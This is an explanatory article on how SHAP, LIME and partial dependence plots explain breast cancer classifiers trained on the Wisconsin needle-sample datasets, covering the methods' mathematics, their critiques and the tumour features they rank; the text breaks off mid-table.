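# Post-hoc explanation methods in breast cancer diagnosis: what SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots reveal about tumour features

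## What do these tools explain, and on what data?

SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots are methods for working out which inputs drive a trained computer model's predictions. In breast cancer research, that model is usually a classifier, a program that here labels a case benign or malignant. Its inputs, called features, can be measurements such as the area of a cell nucleus, patient details such as age, or patches of a mammogram. Researchers apply the methods after training the classifier, to see which features pushed its predictions towards or away from cancer. Much of this work uses two small public collections of needle samples from the University of Wisconsin, so its findings about tumours depend on what those collections contain.

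### From mammogram to biopsy

People usually discover breast cancer through screening or by feeling a lump. Screening relies on mammography, a low-dose X-ray of the breast flattened between two plates, which can show tumours too small to feel. Ultrasound, which often comes next, works well in dense breast tissue, distinguishes solid masses from cysts and can guide a needle, as Sabry, Balaha and colleagues describe in *AI-Driven Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

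Images can raise or lower suspicion of cancer, but a firm diagnosis requires cells or tissue. The least invasive way to get them is a fine-needle aspirate (FNA), in which a doctor draws loose cells from the lump through a thin needle and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A biopsy removes a piece of solid tissue, through a wider needle or by surgery, and a pathologist's examination of that tissue is the gold standard. FNA remains useful where clinics cannot offer wider-needle biopsies (Bamodu, Nezam and Chung, *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, 2026). In *The Yokohama System for Reporting Breast Cytopathology*, Yu, Gan and Gong (2023) describe an international standard that sorts FNA samples into five categories by risk of malignancy. The medical team then weighs the category together with the clinical and imaging findings,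 which doctors call the triple test.

A classifier could be used at any of these steps, and large trials have already tested AI in screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to assign it to one or two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, presented the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual two readers, with no rise in false alarms. The reading workload fell by 44%, and many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

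Britain is now recruiting for EDITH, a larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to 张's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

### What a classifier does

A classifier learns from cases whose diagnosis doctors already know. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. For a new case, the classifier returns a score, often between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a predicted diagnosis. Researchers test the classifier on cases they kept out of training.

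Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. 张 reports that fewer than 1% of British screening mammograms show signs of cancer, so a program that labelled every image clear would be right about 99% of the time but detect no cancers. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of cancers that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of benign cases that it correctly clears. The AUC, or area under the curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

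Recall depends on which class the software treats as the target, so published figures need careful reading. Bamodu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on 114 held-out Wisconsin samples, 42 of them malignant, and report a recall of 0.986 for logistic regression. That figure matches 71 of the 72 benign samples but no whole number of the 42 malignant ones (41 would give 0.976). The published recall therefore appears to be the share of benign samples correctly classified. Another of their classifiers, which compares a new case with the most similar old ones, had perfect recall and three false positives. On this reading, the three were cancers that it classified as benign, errors that recall for the malignant class would have counted.

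Some classifiers are easy to inspect. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so anyone can look at the weights. A random forest is harder to follow. The one that Bamodu and colleagues trained combines the outputs of 300 decision trees, each a sequence of up to ten yes-or-no questions. Neural networks for images can have millions of weights. People call these models black boxes because someone can print every number in them and still be unable to trace why one tumour scored higher than another.

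### Explaining a prediction after the fact

Logistic regression can be interpreted directly from its weights. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to the finished model. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global one describes the model's behaviour over many cases. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they work on any classifier, but model-specific methods need access to the model's internals. Grad-CAM, for example, uses a neural network's internal gradients to draw a heatmap over an image.

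SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Researchers rank the features by averaging the absolute values of these attributions over many cases. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one case to show which features most influenced the classifier's prediction for it. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the classifier's average prediction changes as one feature moves through its range.

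These methods explain the classifier. A large attribution for nuclear area means that the classifier's score depends heavily on area. Determining whether large nuclei matter in tumours requires separate biological evidence.

SHAP was the most popular model-agnostic method in a review by Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues (2024), *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction*. They found 30 peer-reviewed journal articles from January 2017 to July 2023 that applied explanation methods to breast cancer data, and 13 of these used SHAP. Twelve of the 13 used it to explain ensembles, which combine many smaller models (usually decision trees), and none used it to explain a deep neural network. The reviewers attribute this to SHAP's fast algorithm for tree models.

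The count is now more than three years old and was probably low even then. The search excluded 34 conference papers and seven preprints, and it relied on keywords for explainable or interpretable AI, so it could have missed studies that drew a PDP without using those terms. The 13 also include work on survival as well as diagnosis. The newer review by Sabry and colleagues covers 65 studies from 2018 to 2024, but its total does not update the earlier figure because the review is about AI on breast images in general, with explanation as one theme.

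### The two Wisconsin datasets

William Wolberg, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to diagnose breast lumps from a needle sample alone. He began with eleven visible characteristics that earlier reports had linked to malignancy and kept the nine that differed clearly between his benign and malignant samples. Street explains in *Toward Automated Cancer Diagnosis* that a physician graded each sample's characteristics under the microscope from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for a higher chance of cancer.

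These grades make up the older dataset, WBC. Its record, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992), lists 699 cases that Wolberg reported in eight batches between January 1989 and November 1991. Of these, 458 are benign and 241 are malignant. Some grades for bare nuclei are missing.

Clump thickness records whether the cells lie in a single layer or pile up in several. Other grades cover how uniform the cells are in size and shape, how well they stick together and how many are dividing. Higher grades point towards cancer on every scale, so a 10 for "bland chromatin" or "normal nucleoli" does too, despite the reassuring name.

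Bare nuclei, which lack the cytoplasm that normally surrounds a nucleus, are the hardest feature to interpret. *Novel Mathematical Model of Breast Cancer Diagnostics Using an Associative Pattern Classification* describes them as a finding in benign tumours, but Khater, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for the Classification of Breast Cancer*, take a 10 to mean the highest degree of clumping. It is safest to read a high grade as a physician's judgement that this aspect of the sample looked malignant. The grade is probably not a simple count of bare nuclei.

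Grading by eye varies a good deal between observers, and the Wisconsin group wanted consistent measurements. The computer scientist Nick Street joined in 1990 to work on digital images of the slides, according to a project history from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. This work produced the second dataset, WDBC, which covers 569 consecutive patients, 212 with cancer and 357 with benign fibrocystic masses, as Wolberg, Street and colleagues report in *Computer-derived nuclear features distinguish malignant from benign breast cytology* (1995).

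Street's *Xcyt* describes how the data were collected. All the patients had lumps that a doctor could feel, and the hospital began collecting the samples in 1984. Surgical biopsy confirmed the cancers, and repeated check-ups confirmed the benign cases. For each sample, the physician picked a region of the slide where the nuclei were easy to tell apart, and a camera on the microscope digitised it. An operator then roughly outlined the nuclei with a mouse, and the software tightened each outline until it fitted the edge of the nucleus. An image could contain about 5 to 200 nuclei.

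The software took ten measurements of every nucleus. The definitions below paraphrase Street's account and the official UCI Machine Learning Repository record, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995).

| Measurement | What it records |
|---|---|
| Radius | Average distance from the centre of the nucleus to its edge |
| Perimeter | Length of the edge |
| Area | Number of pixels inside the edge |
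| Texture | How much the shade of grey varies inside the nucleus |
| Smoothness | How much neighbouring radii differ; a high value means a rough edge |
| Compactness | Perimeter squared relative to area; lowest for a circle |
| Concavity | How severe the dents in the outline are |
| Concave points | How many points on the outline lie in a dent |
| Symmetry | How far the two sides differ; a high value means a lopsided nucleus |
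| Fractal dimension | How intricate the outline is at a fine scale |

Texture here does not refer to how a lump feels to the hand. Concavity and concave points are easy to confuse. Concavity measures how severe the dents in the outline are, and concave points measures how much of the outline they take up. The released values for concave points are fractions, not counts. In Bamodu and colleagues' table, the "worst" concave points value averages 0.182 in malignant samples and 0.074 in benign ones.

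A sample contains many nuclei, so the dataset summarises each measurement by its mean, standard error and "worst" value, giving 30 features in all. The standard error reflects how much the nuclei differ among themselves. Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian's *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* (1995) defines "worst" as the average of the three largest values in the image. A sample with a few huge nuclei among many ordinary ones can therefore have an unremarkable mean area and a very high worst area. The three largest values may come from different nuclei for different measurements. Clump thickness has no counterpart in WDBC because a flat image loses the depth of the sample.

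WDBC is still in regular use. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, from October 2026, uses the same 569 samples. Reusing the dataset makes results easy to compare, but it also means that a good part of the field relies on data collected at one hospital some 35 years ago. Both datasets come from Wolberg's patients over overlapping years, so they don't provide two independent tests of a finding. Neither includes the patient's age or family history. In WDBC, 37% of samples are malignant, far above the rate in screening, and the dataset deliberately excludes tumours too small to feel.

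The choice of features matters just as much. Wolberg picked characteristics that he expected to mark malignancy, and Street's first computer measurements followed some of them. The selection worked so well that in 1993 a linear classifier using only three of the 30 features could separate most cases. When SHAP ranks nuclear size or concave points near the top, it is ranking features that specialists already suspected were signs of malignancy, and it cannot rank a property that they never measured. A high score on held-out WDBC samples also does not show that a classifier would work on another clinic's slides, a limit that Bamodu and colleagues acknowledge for their study.

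## How do SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots arrive at an explanation?

SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots all explain a classifier by changing its inputs and recording how its score changes. A partial dependence plot shows the average score when every patient is given the same value of one feature. SHAP mixes one patient's feature values with those of other patients. LIME scores thousands of altered copies of one patient's data and fits a simple formula to the results. For each method, someone has to choose the replacement values, and many of the methods' weaknesses come from that choice.

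### Dividing up a prediction with SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average increase in profit when that person joins, taken over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there.

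Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Other researchers had already done this. What Lundberg and Lee added was a proof that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, shared one additive form, and that only Shapley values gave that form a particular set of desirable properties. The attribution for feature $i$ is

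$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the classifier's average score when only the features in $S$ are fixed at the patient's values. The term in square brackets is the change in that score when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features join one at a time in random order.

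Suppose a classifier uses three features (nuclear area, concave points and texture) and rates one patient's sample as very likely malignant. The scores below for this patient are invented.

| Features taken from the patient | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Area | 0.60 |
| Concave points | 0.70 |
| Texture | 0.40 |
| Area and concave points | 0.90 |
| Area and texture | 0.65 |
| Concave points and texture | 0.72 |
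| All three | 0.95 |

Without any of the patient's three feature values, the best available guess is the average score over other patients, 0.37. The classifier gives a score of 0.95 when it has all three values. SHAP divides the difference of 0.58 among the features. The features can be added in six different orders, and each feature's share can change with the order.

| Order of joining | Area | Concave points | Texture |
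|---|---|---|---|
| Area, concave points, texture | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Area, texture, concave points | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Concave points, area, texture | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Concave points, texture, area | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Texture, area, concave points | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Texture, concave points, area | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.228** | **0.313** | **0.038** |

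The formula reaches the same averages with fewer terms. For area it gives

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.60-0.37)+\tfrac16(0.90-0.70)+\tfrac16(0.65-0.40)+\tfrac13(0.95-0.72)\approx0.228$$

The rows of the table differ because the amount a feature adds depends on which features come before it. In this example, area adds 0.23 when it comes first but only 0.20 straight after concave points. Averaging over the orders determines how much credit each feature gets for the overlap.

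Apart from rounding, the three shares add up to 0.58. This is the additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

The base value $\phi_0$ is the average score, 0.37 in the example, and $f(x)$ is the patient's score.

### What stands in for a missing feature

Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing. Sathyan, Weinberg and Cohen (2022), in *Interpretable AI for bio-medical applications*, describe SHAP as training a separate model for every combination of features, which for the 30 features of WDBC would mean more than a billion models. Lundberg and Lee attribute that procedure to an older technique called Shapley regression values. SHAP software keeps the one trained classifier and fills the gaps with values from a set of background patients, often a sample of the training data:

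$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E}f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

$E$ is the background set. To find the average score for area alone, the software takes the patient's area, copies concave points and texture from the first background patient, and runs the classifier. It repeats this for every other background patient and averages the results.

The attributions therefore depend on which patients are in the background data. Large nuclei may get a strongly positive attribution for a malignant score when the background is a mixed group of patients, but almost none when it contains only cancer patients, among whom such nuclei may be ordinary. A paper that reports SHAP values without describing the background data leaves out part of their definition.

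Copying values this way also ignores correlations between features, so the patient's area may end up next to a radius from someone whose nuclei are half the size. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's own definition averaged only over cases consistent with the patient's known values, and they offered the simpler version as an approximation. Values that follow the original definition are called conditional or observational Shapley values. They avoid impossible combinations of values, but they are hard to estimate because few patients share exactly the same measurements, and they can credit a feature that the classifier never uses if it is correlated with one that it does use.

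SHAP's developers think each version suits a different purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends observational values for scientific discovery. In an experiment on gene activity, observational values identified more of the truly important features than interventional values did when the model was linear and kept only a few inputs. Interventional values describe what the model does with its inputs. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that interventional values are much easier to compute. A study that uses interventional values to learn about tumours is therefore using the version better suited to learning about the classifier.

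### KernelExplainer, TreeExplainer and LinearExplainer

Even with a single classifier, scoring a billion groups of features for each patient is impractical. The shap package for Python has several shortcuts, and the right one depends on the type of model.

KernelExplainer works on any classifier. It scores a sample of feature groups and fits a linear regression to the scores, with a 1 for each feature in the group and a 0 for each feature outside it. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression covers all the groups and gives a group of $s$ features out of $M$ the weight

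$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The largest weights go to groups that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With 30 features, a group of one has a weight of 1/30 and a group of 15 has a weight of less than a billionth. The formula gives the empty and full groups infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up to the prediction. Because KernelExplainer samples only some of the groups, its results contain random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

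TreeExplainer is for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced it to compute exact Shapley values by working through the branches of each tree, in a time that stays manageable as the number of features grows. It needs access to the trees, so this version of SHAP is model-specific. It has two settings. One uses background patients as described above, and Chen and colleagues class its results as free of both bias and random error. The other needs no background set and instead uses the number of training cases that went down each branch to approximate the conditional values, which can introduce bias. Two studies that both report using TreeExplainer may therefore have computed different quantities.

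LinearExplainer handles models that add up weighted features, such as logistic regression before the final conversion to a probability. If the background is the ordinary kind that ignores correlations, the attribution is simply

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight and $\bar x_i$ the feature's average. With a weight of 0.004 per pixel, a nuclear area 250 pixels above average earns an attribution of +1. Lundberg and Lee print the base value as the model's constant term alone, but the sum comes out right only if the base value also includes $\sum_i w_i\bar x_i$.

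### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the base value and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the patient's score. For the invented patient it would start at 0.37, rise by 0.04 for texture, 0.23 for area and 0.31 for concave points, and end at 0.95. Bars that raise the score are usually red, and bars that lower it are blue.

The first thing to check is the unit, which in the example is a difference in probability, so area accounts for about 23 percentage points. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, show a waterfall plot for a heart patient whose attributions add up to −0.19, and describe this as a risk about 36% below the average patient's. Both figures are correct, because 0.19 is about 36% of an average risk of roughly 0.53, but a reader who took the bars for relative risks would misjudge them.

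Other plots use log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. This is the usual scale for logistic regression and for gradient-boosted trees. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. An attribution of +1 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and a bar of 0.3 in a log-odds plot is a much smaller effect than a bar of 0.3 in a probability plot.

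A beeswarm plot shows many patients at once. Each row is a feature and each dot is a patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the patient's value for that feature, often red for high and blue for low. If the red dots lie to the right, high values raise the score. The rows normally run from the largest mean absolute SHAP value to the smallest. A feature that adds 0.30 in one patient out of ten and nothing in the rest has the same mean as one that adds 0.03 in every patient, so the spread of the dots can matter as much as the order of the rows.

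Readers also need to know which class the plot explains. Sathyan and colleagues trained a neural network on WDBC and drew the beeswarm for the benign class. Low values of the worst radius appear on the right of their plot because they make a benign prediction more likely. A reader who assumed that right meant malignant would wrongly conclude that small nuclei are a sign of cancer.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a complicated classifier may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME searches for a simple formula $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ there:

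$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

The software first makes many altered copies $z$ of the patient's data $x$. For a table of measurements, it usually draws new values from a distribution based on the training data. For an image, it greys out random superpixels. Each copy also has a simplified form $z'$ that people can read, such as a list of which superpixels remain. The classifier then scores every copy.

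Next, each copy gets a weight according to how close it is to the original:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Finally, the software fits a linear formula in which errors on nearby copies count for more. The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the formula short by limiting it to $K$ features. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick the $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fit those features by ordinary weighted least squares to get the weights that serve as the explanation. In their tests, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

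LIME usually displays the weights as horizontal bars. For one malignant sample, Sathyan and colleagues' chart has bars of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.18 for the worst values of texture, concave points and smoothness, all pointing towards malignancy. These numbers are coefficients of the local formula and need not add up to the classifier's score, although they look like SHAP values.

The kernel width determines which copies count as nearby. A copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02 if the width is 1, and 0.78 if the width is 4. If a tumour's nuclei are so large that the score has levelled off at 0.99, nearly all the copies that count under a narrow kernel also score 0.99, and area gets a weight close to zero. Under a wide kernel, copies with small nuclei and low scores count too, so area gets a large positive weight. The narrow kernel's explanation describes the effect of a small change to this sample,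 while the wide kernel's describes how the sample differs from most others.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' method, the user sets the width. For tabular data, the lime package for Python defaults to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 4.1 for WDBC. This default is a convention with no special connection to tumours. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting its weights, penalty and measure of error by rule of thumb, because with the usual choices the result lacks the properties that Shapley values guarantee. KernelExplainer is in effect LIME with choices that guarantee those properties.

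LIME has a built-in check. If the classifier is strongly curved even close to the patient, no straight-line formula will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose measuring how closely the formula reproduces the classifier's scores for the copies, and showing the user the result. Without that figure, the user can't tell from a LIME chart whether the formula imitates the classifier at all. LIME also generates the copies randomly, so a second run can produce different bars.

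### Partial dependence plots

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001, in *Greedy Function Approximation*, to show what a large ensemble of trees had learned. To draw one for nuclear area, the software sets area to some value $u$ for every patient, leaves all their other features alone, runs the classifier and averages the scores. It then does the same for the next value of $u$:

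$$\mathrm{PD}_j(u)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(u,\,x_{i,-j})$$

The notation $x_{i,-j}$ means all of patient $i$'s features except feature $j$. A rising curve means the average score goes up as area increases. A sudden step shows a threshold, which a ranking of features cannot show.

The score of 0.60 for area alone in the SHAP example is this same average. It equals the height of the partial dependence curve at the patient's own area, provided both methods use the same background patients. SHAP then adds the other features in every possible order.

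A partial dependence curve is an average over patients, so it can hide opposite effects. Suppose that more texture raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8 in half the patients and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in the other half. The curve is flat at 0.5, although texture strongly affects every patient's score. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show these differences by plotting $f(u,x_{i,-j})$ separately for each patient. The partial dependence curve, which is the average of the ICE curves, is a fair summary if they run roughly parallel. If they cross, the feature's effect depends on the values of other features.

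A harder problem is that a partial dependence plot may average over impossible patients. In WDBC, a roughly circular nucleus with a radius of 12 pixels has an area of about 450 pixels. To plot area at 2,000, the software gives that area to every patient, including those whose radius is still 12, even though no nucleus could have both values. The classifier still returns a score, but that score may mean very little because its training data contained nothing similar. Parts of a smooth and convincing curve can therefore rest on combinations of values that never occur. ICE curves have the same weakness, although marking each patient's real value on the plot shows readers how far the curve extends beyond it.

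Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu developed, reduce the problem by moving each patient only a short distance. The software cuts the range of the feature into intervals. For the patients whose real value lies in interval $k$, it finds how much the score changes between the lower edge $z_{k-1}$ and the upper edge $z_k$, and averages those changes. It then adds up the averages from left to right:

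$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(u)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\bigr]-c$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of $n_k$ patients in the interval, $k(u)$ is the interval that contains $u$, and the constant $c$ centres the curve on zero. A patient with a radius of 12 now contributes only to the part of the area curve around 450. However, different patients determine different parts of the curve, so it does not show what would happen to any one patient over the whole range. With a strongly correlated pair such as radius and area, even a short step can produce combinations of values outside the real data if the intervals are wide.

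Permutation importance often appears beside these plots. It measures how much the classifier's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients. If accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.91, the feature's importance is 0.05. Unlike SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots, this measure needs the true diagnoses. It can also rank features differently from SHAP. For example, a feature that moves scores between 0.90 and 0.99 has sizeable SHAP values, but shuffling it may not change any of the classifier's diagnoses. Shuffling creates impossible patients in the same way as a partial dependence plot.

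### What the SHAP axioms guarantee

Researchers often prefer SHAP because of its mathematical foundation. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the simplified input gets zero. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution must be at least as large there.

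The theorem guarantees a consistent division of the value function $v$, but it takes $v$ as given and cannot show that $v$ was the right choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and points out that the choice of $v$ has consequences of its own. Interventional and observational SHAP values both satisfy the axioms but can differ for the same patient.

Some critics argue that the usual value function gives plainly wrong answers. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values for the patient are enough to fix the prediction. They computed exact Shapley values for small classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and found that some irrelevant features had non-zero Shapley values and some relevant features had Shapley values of zero.

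*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example with only two features. The example's scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, are as follows.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Suppose a patient has a 1 for both features. The score is 0.7 whenever feature 1 is 1, regardless of feature 2, yet SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of zero. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average score is 0.6. Learning feature 1 first raises the average to 0.7, a change of +0.1. Learning feature 2 first raises it to 0.8, and learning feature 1 then lowers it to 0.7, a change of −0.1. The two changes for feature 1 cancel, so feature 2 gets the full 0.1 difference between the patient's score and the average.

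One objection is that relevance and attribution are different measures, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that earlier advocates of Shapley values had promised this agreement by claiming that a feature with no influence on a prediction receives a contribution of zero.

Chen and colleagues, who include SHAP's creators, addressed this point in 2022, before these critiques appeared. They wrote that the axioms always hold for the game, meaning the function $v$, and that people should not mistake this for a guarantee about the model. On that reading the example contains no error, because Feature 2 does change the average score when it comes first, and SHAP reports that change correctly. Chen and colleagues also defended rival versions of SHAP, because any method must decide how to treat correlated features, and even a linear model's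 weights become ambiguous when its inputs are correlated.

Under this defence, the mathematics holds, but a zero in a bar chart need not mean that the feature played no part, as most readers would assume. The critics also keep Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function and propose a replacement based on logic. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva presented the resulting tool, nuSHAP, and called rigorous explanation with SHAP or LIME "a myth". The critics' counterexamples are small and deliberately constructed, so they prove that SHAP can mislead in this way, but not how often it does so for a classifier of tumour measurements.

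Rankings over many patients have a similar gap. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every real data point. The model's scores on filled-in combinations that never occur in the data exactly cancel the feature's effect. A mean absolute SHAP value of zero therefore does not prove that a classifier ignores a feature. They propose shuffling every column of the data independently before computing the values, and prove that a small average then does justify dropping the feature.

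### Can an attribution predict what a change would do?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that attributions can fail completely to indicate how a small change in a feature would affect the score. A positive attribution for nuclear area doesn't guarantee that a slightly larger area would raise the score or that a slightly smaller one would lower it, although people naturally read it that way.

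If a classifier has only one feature, additivity forces that feature's SHAP attribution to equal the patient's score minus the average score. If the patient scores 0.9 and the average is 0.4, the attribution is +0.5, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around the patient's feature value. The attribution therefore doesn't show how the score would change if the feature changed slightly.

The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the average, and linear, meaning that a feature which acts separately from the rest gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP is both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a patient. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

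$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

In the worst case, a test that correctly identifies 80% of the models that behave one way also wrongly flags at least 80% of those that behave the other way, which is no better than guessing. The proof changes the model only far from the patient, among the background cases, and shows that this can give the attribution any value.

The result requires a flexible model, such as a neural network, and background data that extend beyond the patient's neighbourhood. Tree ensembles do not strictly meet the first condition because their scores change in steps, but the single-feature example still applies to them. Linear models are an exception because their behaviour can be recovered from the attributions, though not from the sign alone. If area has a positive weight, a patient with a below-average area gets a negative attribution, even though increasing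 the area would raise the score.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five standard data tables and three image collections, none of them about breast cancer. They moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the direction or the size of the model's response. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. Their version of LIME drew its copies very close to the original case, so its good results may not hold for a wide kernel.

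For questions of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the classifier again and looking at the new score. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect whether a fairly smooth model responded to any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing a single feature in a single patient takes far fewer runs, and plotting the results gives that patient's ICE curve.

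## Which features do they flag in measurements of cell nuclei?

SHAP usually ranks nuclear size or the dents in the nuclear outline first in WDBC, which holds computer measurements of nuclei, and texture often comes close behind. Bare nuclei came first in WBC, which holds a physician's grades. Pathologists look for much the same signs, which suggests that the classifiers rely on sensible information. But the match is weak evidence that they discovered anything, because the Wisconsin group built the features to capture those signs.

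### Bare nuclei and clump thickness in WBC

Khater and colleagues published one of the early studies in 2023, using both Wisconsin datasets. They trained four kinds of classifier on WBC. Two of its nine grades, uniformity of cell size and uniformity of cell shape, are almost duplicates (correlation 0.91), so the researchers dropped one. With that grade removed, the best classifier was k-nearest neighbours, which scores a new sample by the share of malignant cases among the five known samples most similar to it. It classified 97.7% of the test samples correctly.

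Permutation importance ranked bare nuclei first, clump thickness second and bland chromatin third. SHAP gave the same top two but ranked bland chromatin sixth out of eight. One ranking includes uniformity of cell shape and the other uniformity of cell size. The researchers seem to have dropped a different feature each time, so the two rankings may not describe exactly the same classifier.

Their published correlations help to explain the order. Bare nuclei has a correlation of 0.82 with the diagnosis, but so do both uniformity grades. Clump thickness ranks above bland chromatin despite a weaker correlation with the diagnosis (0.72 against 0.76), and it overlaps less with most of the other grades. When the software shuffles bland chromatin, the classifier can still get similar information from other grades, whereas clump thickness is harder to replace. A high rank therefore reflects both how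 strongly a feature is linked to cancer and how little it overlaps with the rest.

In the partial dependence plot for bare nuclei, the average malignancy score rose with the grade, most steeply from 8 to 10. The software calculated the curve at only six points, so the plot cannot show exactly where the rise begins.

### A strange corner in the two-way plot

Khater and colleagues also drew a two-way partial dependence plot, which shows the average score when two features are set to each pair of values. They chose clump thickness and marginal adhesion, which both describe how the tissue is organised. Part of their grid appears below.

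| Clump thickness | Adhesion grade 1 | Adhesion grade 3 | Adhesion grade 7 | Adhesion grade 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.337 | 0.371 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.369 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.544 |
| 8 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.384 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.423 | 0.421 | 0.456 |

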